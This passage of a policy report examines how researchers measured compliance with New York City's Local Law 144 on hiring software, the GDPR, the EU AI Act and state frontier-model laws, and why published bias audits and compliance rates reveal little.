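# Compliance with early AI laws: what the studies measured, why the gaps arose, and what follows for rules on frontier models

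## The laws that were studied and what measuring compliance involves

The European Union's Data Protection Directive restricted significant decisions made by machines alone as early as 1995. Since 2018, a small number of binding rules have required organisations that build or use automated systems and artificial intelligence to produce some kind of record: a risk assessment, an outside audit, a notice to the people affected, or a public account of how a model works. Researchers and government auditors have tried to find out whether organisations produce these records. New York City's Local Law 144, on hiring software, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) have been in force longest. The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, California's SB 53 and New York State's RAISE Act apply to companies that develop large AI models, and the oldest of these duties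 took effect only in August 2025.

### Rules on automated decisions

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated employment decision tools (AEDTs) to assess job applicants or candidates for promotion in the city. Software counts as an AEDT only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The city enacted the law in 2021, it took effect on 1 January 2023, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

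The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), sets out what an employer must do. An independent auditor must have carried out a bias audit of the tool within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each race or ethnicity group, or how highly it scores them, and the impact ratio, which is one group's rate divided by that of the most favoured group. The employer must publish a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool. It must also tell candidates who live in the city, ten business days ahead, that it will use such a tool and which qualifications the tool will assess. A software vendor may commission the audit, but the employer remains legally responsible. If the audit shows large gaps between groups, this law does not require the employer to change the tool or stop using it. That question falls under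 general discrimination law, which the city's Commission on Human Rights enforces.

The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018 and binds any "controller", meaning an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. National data protection authorities enforce it. Three of its provisions bear on automated decisions:

- Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. The controller must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures against them. It need not publish the result.
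- Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Exceptions exist for contracts, for decisions that other law authorises, and for explicit consent.
- Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person to ask whether a controller makes such decisions about them and, if so, to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

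### Rules on general-purpose and frontier models

The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their own products, cover every provider that places such a model on the EU market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this is true wherever the provider is based, so American and Chinese developers are covered too.

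Article 53 (European Commission's online text) requires all these providers to keep technical documentation available to regulators on request, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they count as models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. For these models, Article 55 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds duties to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack. Providers may rely on an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance with both articles.

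These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market from that date. Providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the rules, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request documents, demand access to a model for testing, require changes and have a model withdrawn. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the duties or giving a misleading answer to a request. According to *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission plans to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and use its formal powers for cases that talks do not settle.

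Another part of the Act, on "high-risk" AI systems, would be the natural European counterpart to Local Law 144, since it covers hiring software as well as uses in credit and education. No one can yet measure compliance with its main requirements, which were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Its recitals give late technical standards and late national supervisory arrangements as reasons for the delay.

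In the United States, the first comparable rules came from the states. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, including affiliates. A large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it tests for and addresses catastrophic risks, and must keep it up to date. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, and a large developer's report must also summarise its risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent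 danger. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries, every three months by default, of the risks from models they use internally. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, as the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) notes.

New York State's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect a year later, on 1 January 2027. The legislature has repealed and replaced the operative text since the Act was first passed, so accounts from 2025 may be misleading. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's thresholds and most of its duties,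 often word for word. The main differences are in supervision. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The Attorney General can seek up to $3 million for a repeat violation. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the office, renew it every two years and share the cost of running the scheme. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed.

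### Publishing, internal processes and conduct

These laws combine three kinds of duty, some of which are easier for outsiders to check than others. SB 53 includes all three in one sentence, which requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Anyone can check online whether a company has published its framework. Implementation is harder to check because it happens inside the company. Compliance is also harder to check because it depends on what staff do over months or years, including when following the framework would delay or prevent a release.

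| Law | Publish or disclose | Carry out an internal process | Behave in a certain way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Audit summary; notice to candidates | Yearly bias audit by an independent auditor | Do not use a tool without audit and notice |
| GDPR | Answer to a person who asks (Article 15) | Impact assessment (Article 35) | No significant decisions by machine alone, outside the exceptions (Article 22) |
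| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Summary of training content | Technical documentation; model evaluations for systemic risk | Mitigate systemic risks; secure the model |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Safety framework; transparency reports | Risk assessments, including of internal use | Follow the framework; make no materially false statements about risk |

Publication is the easiest duty to check because the evidence is public and the statute lists what to look for. A researcher can visit a few hundred websites in weeks, and a second researcher can repeat the search. But some disclosures go only to individuals. An employer can put the Local Law 144 notice on its website or in a job posting, where a researcher can find it, or send it to candidates by mail or email. Only the person who files a request under Article 15 sees the reply. To study disclosures sent to individuals, a researcher has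 to apply for the job or file the request, or find people who have.

Evidence of an internal process is kept in an organisation's files, which regulators can demand. Everyone else depends on interviews, surveys and whatever the organisation volunteers. California exempts frontier developers' incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk from its public records act, and New York has similar exemptions, so an outsider cannot tell whether a particular company has filed. The public will get anonymised, aggregated information on incidents from January 2027 in California and a year later in New York.

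Conduct is even harder to check, because good and bad conduct can leave the same paper trail. Under Article 22, for example, if a loan officer approves every rejection that the software proposes, the file shows a human decision, just as it would if the officer had weighed each case. To tell the difference, an investigator would have to watch the work or test how often the officer departs from the software. It is also hard to check whether a developer has kept a promise to review its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house, because outsiders may not know that the model exists. A few breaches are visible from outside, such as a model going on sale before its transparency report appears. Otherwise, knowledge of conduct comes mostly from regulators' inspections, accidents and employees, which is one reason SB 53 protects staff who report violations.

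### The compliance rate and its denominator

The usual summary of a compliance study is a percentage. The compliance rate is the number of organisations seen to meet a duty, divided by the number the duty applies to:

compliance rate = *C* / *N*

Counting *C* takes patience and a clear rule for what qualifies. *N* is harder to determine because it depends on the law's scope, which is the set of organisations, tools or models the duty applies to. Scope usually depends on facts that only the organisation knows.

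Suppose a researcher checks 200 employers in New York City and finds 10 summaries of bias audits. If all 200 use tools that the law covers, the compliance rate is 5%. If only 20 do, it is 50%, and if only the 10 that published do, it is 100%. The researcher would see the same websites in all three cases. The true rate could even be below 5%, because some of the 10 may have published voluntarily and would then belong in neither *C* nor *N*. Lucas Wright and colleagues, who studied Local Law 144, coined the term "null compliance" for this inability to tell whether a missing document is a violation.

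Calculating a compliance rate requires knowing how many cases a law covers, and that number is hard to establish for a different reason under each law. Whether Local Law 144 applies depends on how heavily a recruiter relies on a score. Article 35 of the GDPR applies when processing is likely to be high-risk, which the controller judges first, and there is no public register of the processing that qualifies. SB 53's coverage depends on computing power and revenue, and developers often don't disclose their computing power. California's legislators recognized this difficulty and required the state's Department of Technology to advise each year from 2027 on whether to update the definitions, taking into account how far people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

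Official lists offer some help. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and New York will list the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. But the New York list will omit any developer that ignores the duty to file, so anyone who used it as the denominator in a compliance study would leave out the companies that are most important to count.

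There are few enough frontier developers to list by name, which removes much of the guesswork but means that a single company can noticeably change the compliance rate. If six of eight developers comply, the rate is 75%. If a ninth turns out to be in scope and has published nothing, the rate falls to 67%. The result also depends on whether companies or models are counted. Some duties apply to a company and others to each model it releases, so a developer with one good report and four missing ones can count as compliant or as mostly non-compliant.

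### Missing, poor and false documents

Researchers must also choose what to count in the numerator, because a document can be missing or poor. A document is missing if a diligent search does not find it, but the search may have overlooked it, and its absence is a violation only if the duty applied. A poor document is public but leaves out something the law requires, such as a bias audit summary without the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. Researchers can score such gaps against the statute, which is nearly mechanical where the law lists the required items and much less so where it requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary. Some gaps are legal, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns permit.

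A false document, such as a transparency report describing tests that the company never ran, may look complete. Close reading will not reliably reveal that it is false, so someone has to compare it with internal records or rerun the tests. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, so a prosecutor would need evidence of what the company knew at the time as well as evidence of the error.

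A study that counts any published document will report a higher compliance rate than one that counts only complete documents, and a study that could check whether the documents were true might report an even lower one. Two researchers can therefore study the same companies in the same month and publish very different percentages without either making a mistake.

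## Searching employers' websites for bias audits and notices

An employer that Local Law 144 covers must post its audit summary in the employment section of its website, so the simplest way to study compliance is to check employers' websites. In the autumn of 2023, about four months after enforcement began, students at Cornell University checked the websites of 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law applied to, partly because of how the city defined an AEDT, so 18 out of 391, or about 5%, is not a compliance rate.

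### How the students searched

The researchers came from Cornell, the research institute Data & Society and the consumer organisation Consumer Reports. They started with records from Cornell's careers office, which gave them 568 employers that had hired graduates of the classes of 2021 and 2022. An employer qualified if it had hired a communication or information science major, or at least two students from any subject. The researchers added the country's 100 top-ranked internship providers and the employers whose audits they had found in a pilot search during the law's first month. They then dropped businesses far from New York or with no presence in the United States, which left 511, and drew 391 of these at random.

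This list does not represent the city's employers as a whole. Cornell graduates tend to go into professional jobs, and the use of hiring software may differ in other sectors. Including the 14 employers found in the pilot also pushed the result upwards, since they were on the list because they had published an audit. If all 14 were among the 511, a random draw of 391 would include about 11 of them, more than half of the 18 audits in the final count. The size of the distortion is uncertain because some of the 14 may have recruited at Cornell and so belonged on the list anyway.

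The 155 students took part for extra credit. After an hour's training, each checked four employers between 24 October and 9 November 2023, as a determined applicant might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, and noted whether it was advertising jobs in New York City. They did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

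The students saved anything that might plausibly be an audit report or a notice, to avoid missing any. The researchers then went through the screenshots, links and files and kept the minority that fitted the law's description. Of the records that students had marked as possible audit reports, 31% were audit reports. When several employers had posted the same report from a shared software vendor, the researchers counted it once for each employer.

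Consumer Reports then emailed the employers in two rounds to ask whether the students had overlooked anything. The 387 emails brought 26 completed surveys and 15 other replies by email or phone, which led the researchers to two audit reports that the students had missed. Because so few employers replied, the students may well have missed others.

### What they found

| Employers | Searched | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
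|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The first row is the most informative because notices usually appear alongside job advertisements, and an employer with no vacancies in the city may have had no advertisement to attach one to. Only 11 employers had posted both a bias audit and a notice in a form that met the researchers' reading of the law. The law requires both from any employer that uses an AEDT on candidates in New York, so some of the remaining employers had probably provided only one, unless they sent their notices by email.

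The students described the search as challenging, time-consuming and frustrating. They often ran out of time, after clicking through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 for an audit report. Employers that published the documents put them in the website's footer, in a list of questions about careers, behind a drop-down menu or in a PDF. On large employers' sites, the documents were mixed in with privacy notices, diversity reports, financial audits and pay audits, and even trained students found them hard to tell apart.

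The researchers found one employer that had published a bias audit beneath a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, the tool was not an AEDT. In several supposed notices, employers told applicants that they did not use AEDTs or did not rely on them alone. Not relying on a tool alone doesn't take an employer outside the law, because a tool can be an AEDT without being the only factor in a decision.

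An ordinary job seeker would do worse than the students, who knew what they were looking for and could spend half an hour on each employer. Even a successful search gives the job seeker little to act on. Only three of the notices mentioned what types of data the software collected. A notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one unless another law requires it. The audit reports were mostly tables with little explanation. No law requires employers to publish equivalent figures for their human recruiters, so a job seeker who learned that a program favoured other groups could not tell whether a person would have been fairer.

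### Seven explanations for a missing audit

Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for an unsuccessful search. The table shows what each one would mean under the city's rule.

| Explanation | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use automated hiring tools | No |
| It uses such a tool but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is in scope |
| It has decided that its tool is out of scope | Only if that decision is wrong |
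| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to limit its legal risk | Yes |
| It has an audit and sends its notices by email or post | Not by sending notices that way, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It has posted the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, since the rule requires a "clear and conspicuous" place |

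If an employer sends its notices by email or post, that explains why there is no notice on its website, but not why there is no audit. Each of the other explanations could account for both.

Some evidence supports several of these explanations. Of the 26 employers that completed the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, because they either had no such tool or had judged it to be out of scope. The two audits discovered through the emails were online but hard to find. There is also evidence that some employers deliberately withheld audits. For a companion study, *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked in or around the new auditing business. According to Wright and colleagues, several audit providers described clients who had paid for an audit of an in-scope tool and then declined to publish the audit.

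Such a client may be acting rationally. Publishing unfavourable figures could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, whereas Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for withholding an audit at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Even that maximum is debatable, because the law does not make clear whether violations are counted per system, per applicant or per job posting. The interviews make it likely that some employers were breaking the law, but a website search cannot identify them, because an employer that withholds an audit looks the same as one that hires without automated tools.

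This is why the researchers use the term "null compliance". An employer in this category has either obeyed the law or broken it, but the public cannot tell which. An investigator can therefore count the employers that have visibly complied but not the violators.

The same uncertainty weakens the law's enforcement, which depends on complaints. To make a well-founded complaint, a job seeker would need to know that the employer used a tool and that the law covered it. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints to the city when they published.

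### When hiring software counts as an AEDT

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines an AEDT as a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, that issues a "simplified output" such as a score, classification or recommendation. The law covers such a tool only if the employer uses the output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" about hiring or promotion. Groves and colleagues knew of no product that fully replaces human judgement in hiring, so in practice the law's reach depends on what "substantially assist" means.

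The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) gave the phrase a precise meaning in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool is in scope only if the employer does at least one of the following:

- relies solely on the output and considers no other factor;
- uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions that it reached from other factors, including human decisions.

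These all depend on how an employer uses the software. Suppose two banks in New York license the same program, which gives every applicant a score. Bank A gives the score 40% of the weight in its hiring decisions, an interview 30% and work experience 30%. The score outweighs each of the other criteria, so the program is an AEDT and the law's duties apply. Bank B gives the score 40%, the interview 40% and experience 20%. The score doesn't outweigh the interview, so Bank B has no duties under the law unless it uses the score to overrule its recruiters. The score has the same weight at both banks, and any bias in it does as much harm, but someone who applies to both will get a notice only from Bank A.

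The rule covers decisions about who advances to the next stage, so an employer isn't exempt just because a person makes the final choice. The department gives the example of software that screens résumés and schedules interviews. If Bank B interviewed only applicants who scored above 70, whatever else was in their files, it would be relying solely on the score at that stage, and the rule would apply.

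It is unclear how an outsider could find out how much weight an employer gives a tool's output. A bank may have a written formula, or its recruiters may weigh the factors in their heads. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary of the study for the general public, points out that an employer may list the output as one of several equally important factors while the hiring manager in fact pays most attention to it.

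### How the definition became narrow

The version of Local Law 144 that the Council passed covers only screening for jobs and promotions. The bill as introduced also covered decisions about the "terms, conditions, and privileges of employment", as the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil rights group that works on technology, noted in its comments to the city (2022).

The department's first draft of its rule, published in September 2022, already contained the three alternatives. Ray and Paretti (2022) told employers in *New York City Proposes Rules Automated Employment Decision Tools* that the draft would "define and limit" the statutory phrase. CDT asked the department to leave "substantially assist" with its ordinary meaning, or else to cover any tool whose output was an important or significant factor.

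The second draft, in December, narrowed the definition instead. The first had covered employers that used an output to "overrule or modify" other conclusions, and the department deleted "or modify", saying it wanted to give the definition "greater focus". CDT's *Revised Proposed Rules to Implement Local Law 144 of 2021* (2023) called the result a loophole that "could swallow the law", because an employer could label the output a recommendation and have a person rubber-stamp it. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, predicted in a letter included in DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023) that employers would describe every tool as part of a holistic review in which no factor outweighed the rest. The firm wrote that employers who did so dishonestly would risk a penalty, but that violations would be hard to uncover and harder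 to prove.

The department adopted the final rule in April 2023 without restoring the words, but it slightly widened the technical part of the definition. According to Mondaq's *NYC Issues Final Regulations on Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*, it removed a condition that would have limited the law to programs refined through cross-validation or with training and testing data.

Groves and colleagues attribute the narrow definition to industry lobbying. They read the 46 public comments from January 2023 and found that software vendors and hiring platforms generally considered the law too broad, while civil society groups considered it too narrow. Interviewees who knew the drafting process said that vendors and large employers had tried to weaken the definition. The researchers conclude that it became so narrow that most companies considered their tools exempt.

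This account is plausible, but the evidence for it has limits. Most of the interviewees sold audits or related services, so a broader law would have brought them more clients. Some of the study's authors had submitted comments to the city. The three alternatives were already in the department's first draft, before the public had any draft to comment on, so the dates don't fit a simple account in which industry comments weakened a strong rule. Lobbying may have shaped that draft or the Council's bill, but the January comments are not evidence that it did. Comments are a more likely explanation for the deletion of "or modify", because the department said that issues raised in them had led to the second draft. The study has no count of the companies that considered themselves exempt, only the impressions of people in the business.

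### The employers' case

Employers and vendors had their own arguments for a narrow definition. The law firm Seyfarth argued in *Comments Regarding Proposed Rules to the Use of Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022) that a law covering every recruitment and selection tool would impose "crippling costs" and drive some employers back to slow manual methods. It also complained that the first draft was unclear, for example about whether it covered automated background checks or searches of résumé databases for people who had not applied. The firm thought employers would comply less well if they had to guess under threat of heavy penalties. Workday, which sells personnel software to more than half of the Fortune 500, welcomed the second draft's narrower definition in its *Public Comments on Proposed Rule Amendments* (2023) because it expected the wording to bring certainty to vendors and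 their customers.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Feedback Letter to NYC DCWP* (2023) went further, urging the department to keep only the first alternative, sole reliance on the output, and to exempt the automated searching of résumés. The Chamber argued that such software helps employers consider more candidates during a labour shortage and avoid their own unconscious bias. The department rejected both requests. Had it accepted the first, an employer could have avoided the law by adding any second factor to a decision, however minor.

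Cost is a serious concern, and there is a case for concentrating audits on tools that dominate decisions. A narrow scope also gives employers a reason to rely less on automated scores, and Wright and colleagues accept that this may serve one of the law's purposes. The argument that a narrow scope provides certainty is weaker, because a broad definition can also be clear. Wright and colleagues would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer uses it. Employers and regulators could tell whether a system was covered by reading the product description. This definition would cover more employers and cost them more money, but it would leave much less room for doubt than a rule that depends on how much weight an employer gives the score.

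### The unknown denominator

The 18 audits can still yield a compliance rate if one is willing to assume how many employers the law applied to. Let *s* be the share of the 391 that was in scope, and suppose that every employer that posted an audit was in scope. Then 391 × *s* employers had the duty and 18 met it:

compliance rate = 18 / (391 × *s*) ≈ 4.6% / *s*

| Share in scope (*s*) | Employers in scope | Compliance rate |
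|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 20 | 92% |
| 20% | about 78 | 23% |
| 50% | about 196 | 9% |
| 100% | 391 | 4.6% |

Sampling error affects the estimate far less than the choice of *s* does. The 95% confidence interval for 18 out of 391 is about 3% to 7%, so sampling error could change the estimate by a factor of about two, while raising *s* from 5% to 50% changes it tenfold.

The assumption that every employer that posted an audit was in scope is also doubtful. An employer may publish an audit out of caution or to improve its reputation, and at least one that did so denied that its tool was an AEDT. If four of the 18 had posted voluntarily, the rate at *s* = 20% would fall from 23% to 18%. Audits that the students missed would raise it.

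The value of *s* is uncertain. Wright and colleagues found no reliable source on the percentage of employers that use AEDTs. They cite surveys by the job site Indeed and by SHRM, an association of personnel managers, as signs that AI in recruitment is widespread and growing. But such surveys can give only a loose upper limit, because an employer may use AI to schedule interviews or summarise résumés without having it score or classify anyone. Even an employer whose software does score applicants is in scope only if it gives the score enough weight, and a general question about the use of AI will not reveal that. Groves and colleagues also found no data on how many employers use such tools, or on how many use tools within the law's scope. They reasonably inferred that more than a handful of the city's many thousands of employers should be in scope, but this does not give a percentage.

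The study's own survey doesn't give a reliable estimate of *s*. Three of the 26 employers that completed it thought the law applied to them in some way, which would make *s* about 12% and the compliance rate about 40%. But one of the three had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York in order to comply. Excluding it lowers *s* to 8% and raises the compliance rate to 60%, a change of 20 percentage points from one company's answer. Only 7% of those emailed took part, and they reported their own judgement of whether they were in scope, which is what an outsider would want to check.

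No one appears to have repeated the search in 2025 or 2026. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected published bias audits for *Auditing the Audits*, but they did so to analyse the documents, not to test a sample of employers. Their work therefore adds to the number of known audits without showing what share of employers posted one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) discusses the State Comptroller's audit of the city agency's own checks. The students' figures describe the law's first months, when some employers may not have heard of it and others may have been waiting for an auditor. Neither explanation should account for many missing audits now, more than three years after enforcement began. Wright and colleagues have published their archive, so another class could search for the same employers again and see how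 many have posted since.

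## Reading the bias audits that were published

The published bias audits contain less evidence about bias than their name suggests. Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities, searched for audits over 18 months from July 2023 and analysed all those they found from before early November 2024. They collected 44 reports, some of which cover several tools or types of job. The team counted each combination separately, for a total of 116 audits.

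There was no official register, so the six researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for audits on careers pages, in privacy policies, on auditors' websites and through search engines. Some organisations posted each new audit at the same web address as the last one, which erased the old figures. One report disappeared before the team had saved a proper copy, so they left it out. They think they probably missed others.

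The collection includes audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, whereas an industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use applicant tracking software. The audits therefore describe little of the country's automated hiring. The gap is not a measure of non-compliance, because much of this software may be outside the law's scope.

### Selection rates, impact ratios and the four-fifths rule

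Some hiring tools sort applicants into those who advance and those who don't. For these tools, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool advances. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio is each group's rate divided by the highest rate, so it is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 for men and 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for women.

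Other tools give each applicant a score. For these tools, the auditor calculates the impact ratio from the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of all the applicants in the data.

People usually judge these ratios by the four-fifths rule, which comes from 1978 federal guidelines. Enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. The women in the example have a ratio of exactly 0.8, which meets the threshold. If the tool had advanced 39 of them, their ratio would have been 0.78, which is below it.

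The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law has called the 0.8 threshold "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio above or below it does not establish whether a tool discriminates. The rule also does not account for sample size. With 100 applicants in each group, a tool that treated men and women alike would produce a gap of ten or more applicants by chance about 18% of the time. With 10,000 in each group, a proportionate gap of 1,000 or more would almost never arise by chance.

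Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their ratios but sets no pass mark, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has met this duty. In practice, the 0.8 threshold still matters a great deal. Nine of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed described it as a flawed target that they had to address for their clients. One auditor in the Gerchick collection declared whether each tool had "passed", even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

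### Missing dates and missing renewals

Some of the reports' shortcomings look like breaches of the law. An employer must publish the date it began using the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find this date for 86% of the audits. An employer also needs a new audit every year to keep using a tool, but they found only 13 follow-up reports from 2024 for the 25 reports from 2023.

Neither figure is a violation rate. The law's duties fall on employers, but the collection includes reports that vendors posted about their own products, and only five of the 13 pairs of reports name an employer. A vendor that lets an audit lapse breaks no rule, and neither does an employer that has stopped using the tool. An audit from December 2023 would also still have been valid when the collection ended. The missing dates are harder to excuse where an employer posted the report, though some employers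 may have given the date elsewhere on their websites.

Other departures from the rules affect the reported numbers. An impact ratio should never exceed 1, because it divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did. Most of these came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group, which combined results in a way that sometimes made the comparator a group other than the most selected one. In another report, the auditor seems to have chosen the comparator only from groups that made up more than 2% of applicants.

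A tool can look fairer if the auditor doesn't compare each group with the one that has the highest selection rate. Suppose three groups have selection rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The third group's ratio is 0.67 when compared with the first group, but 0.8 when compared with the second. *Null Compliance* describes a larger omission, in which an audit for the property company Lendlease gave no impact ratios by race or ethnicity.

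### Weaknesses that the rules allow

An auditor can follow the city's rules and still produce figures that reveal little about a particular employer, because the rules allow the auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. According to Groves and colleagues, an employer that relies on pooled data must contribute some of its own, but readers of the reports often can't tell how much.

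Suppose ten employers each assess 100 men and 100 women. Nine of them advance 50 of each. The tenth sets a different cutoff and advances 50 men and 20 women, so its own impact ratio for women is 0.4. In the pooled data, 500 of 1,000 men and 470 of 1,000 women advance, and all ten employers could post the resulting ratio of 0.94.

Pooling may also explain why Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from different employers, which they call "silent duplicates". All of these duplicates came from DCI Consulting Group, and nearly all concerned tools sold by HireVue. The 116 audits are therefore not all independent measurements.

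#### Test data

Auditors are supposed to use historical data, which comes from an employer's actual use of the tool. If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, they may use other data, which the rules call test data. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules do not define "statistically significant" or specify how to create test data, although the published summary must explain how the auditor obtained it.

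Of the 44 reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data. For the remaining 9%, the researchers could not tell which was used. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. With enough random scores, every group's ratio will be close to 1, however biased the real tool is. In another report, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

Test data have a legitimate use, because an employer needs an audit before it first uses a tool and may not yet have historical data. PwC (2026), for example, published an audit completed on 21 May 2026, before it had deployed the tool. It described the figures as based on its "historic data", but under the city's definitions, data from before a tool's first use would normally be test data. PwC gave the earliest date on which it would begin using the tool and reserved the right to argue that the law did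 not apply.

#### Small groups

An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The city adopted this rule because ratios for very small groups are unreliable. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, employers omitted 20% of the impact ratios under this rule, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, compared the threshold with census data for New York City. Native American and Alaska Native women and men each make up about 0.1% of the population, and Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women and men each make up about 0.02%. An auditor whose data resembled the city's population could therefore always omit all four groups. They work for the auditing company Eticas.ai and recommend abolishing the rule.

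The concern about small samples is reasonable, but a minimum number of applicants would address it better than a percentage and would exclude fewer groups. In a dataset of 1,000 applicants, 2% is 20 people, too few for a reliable ratio, while in a pooled dataset of 500,000 it is 10,000 people, which is plenty.

#### The median

The scoring rate has a different weakness, because it compares groups at the median and employers rarely advance exactly the top half of applicants. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) shows how this comparison can hide a difference at other cutoffs. If two groups' scores follow bell curves centred on 50, with standard deviations of 8 and 12, half of each group scores above 50 and the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only people who score above 60, about 11% of the first group and 20% of the second qualify, and the first group's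 ratio is about 0.52.

They also checked whether this happens with real data. A recruitment company gave them scores for 77,460 candidates from ten models, and its cutoff of 50 out of 100. They compared each model's results by sex and by ethnicity, for 20 comparisons in total. In three of them, all by ethnicity, a group fell below 0.8 at the company's cutoff but not at the median. The difference was small in one of the three, with 0.79 at the cutoff and just over 0.80 at the median. In a fourth comparison, a group fell below 0.8 at the median but not at the cutoff. The median was therefore a fair guide for most of this company's comparisons, but it could be wrong in either direction.

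Filippi and colleagues propose calculating the impact ratio at every possible cutoff and reporting either the average ratio or the share of cutoffs at which it reaches 0.8. Where the employer has a fixed cutoff, they say it is better to use that one. All four worked for Holistic AI, which carried out a fifth of the reports in the Gerchick collection, so they had experience with these audits and a commercial interest in how the city designed them.

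#### What an impact ratio leaves out

Even a correctly calculated ratio measures only whether groups advance at similar rates. A tool that picked applicants at random would score very well but be useless for finding qualified people. A low ratio may reflect differences in the applicants' qualifications as well as bias in the tool.

The ratio can also miss differences between types of job. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) is a study of Barcelona's public employment agency, where women made up 51.5% of registered job seekers and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the impact ratios were 0.786 for shortlisting to mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for shortlisting to full-time jobs. The researchers argue that a New York-style audit would have missed these gaps, though that depends on how the auditor divided the data. An audit of a shortlisting tool would at least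 measure shortlisting, but New York's rules allow an auditor to combine different jobs, and Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job for 62% of the audits.

### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

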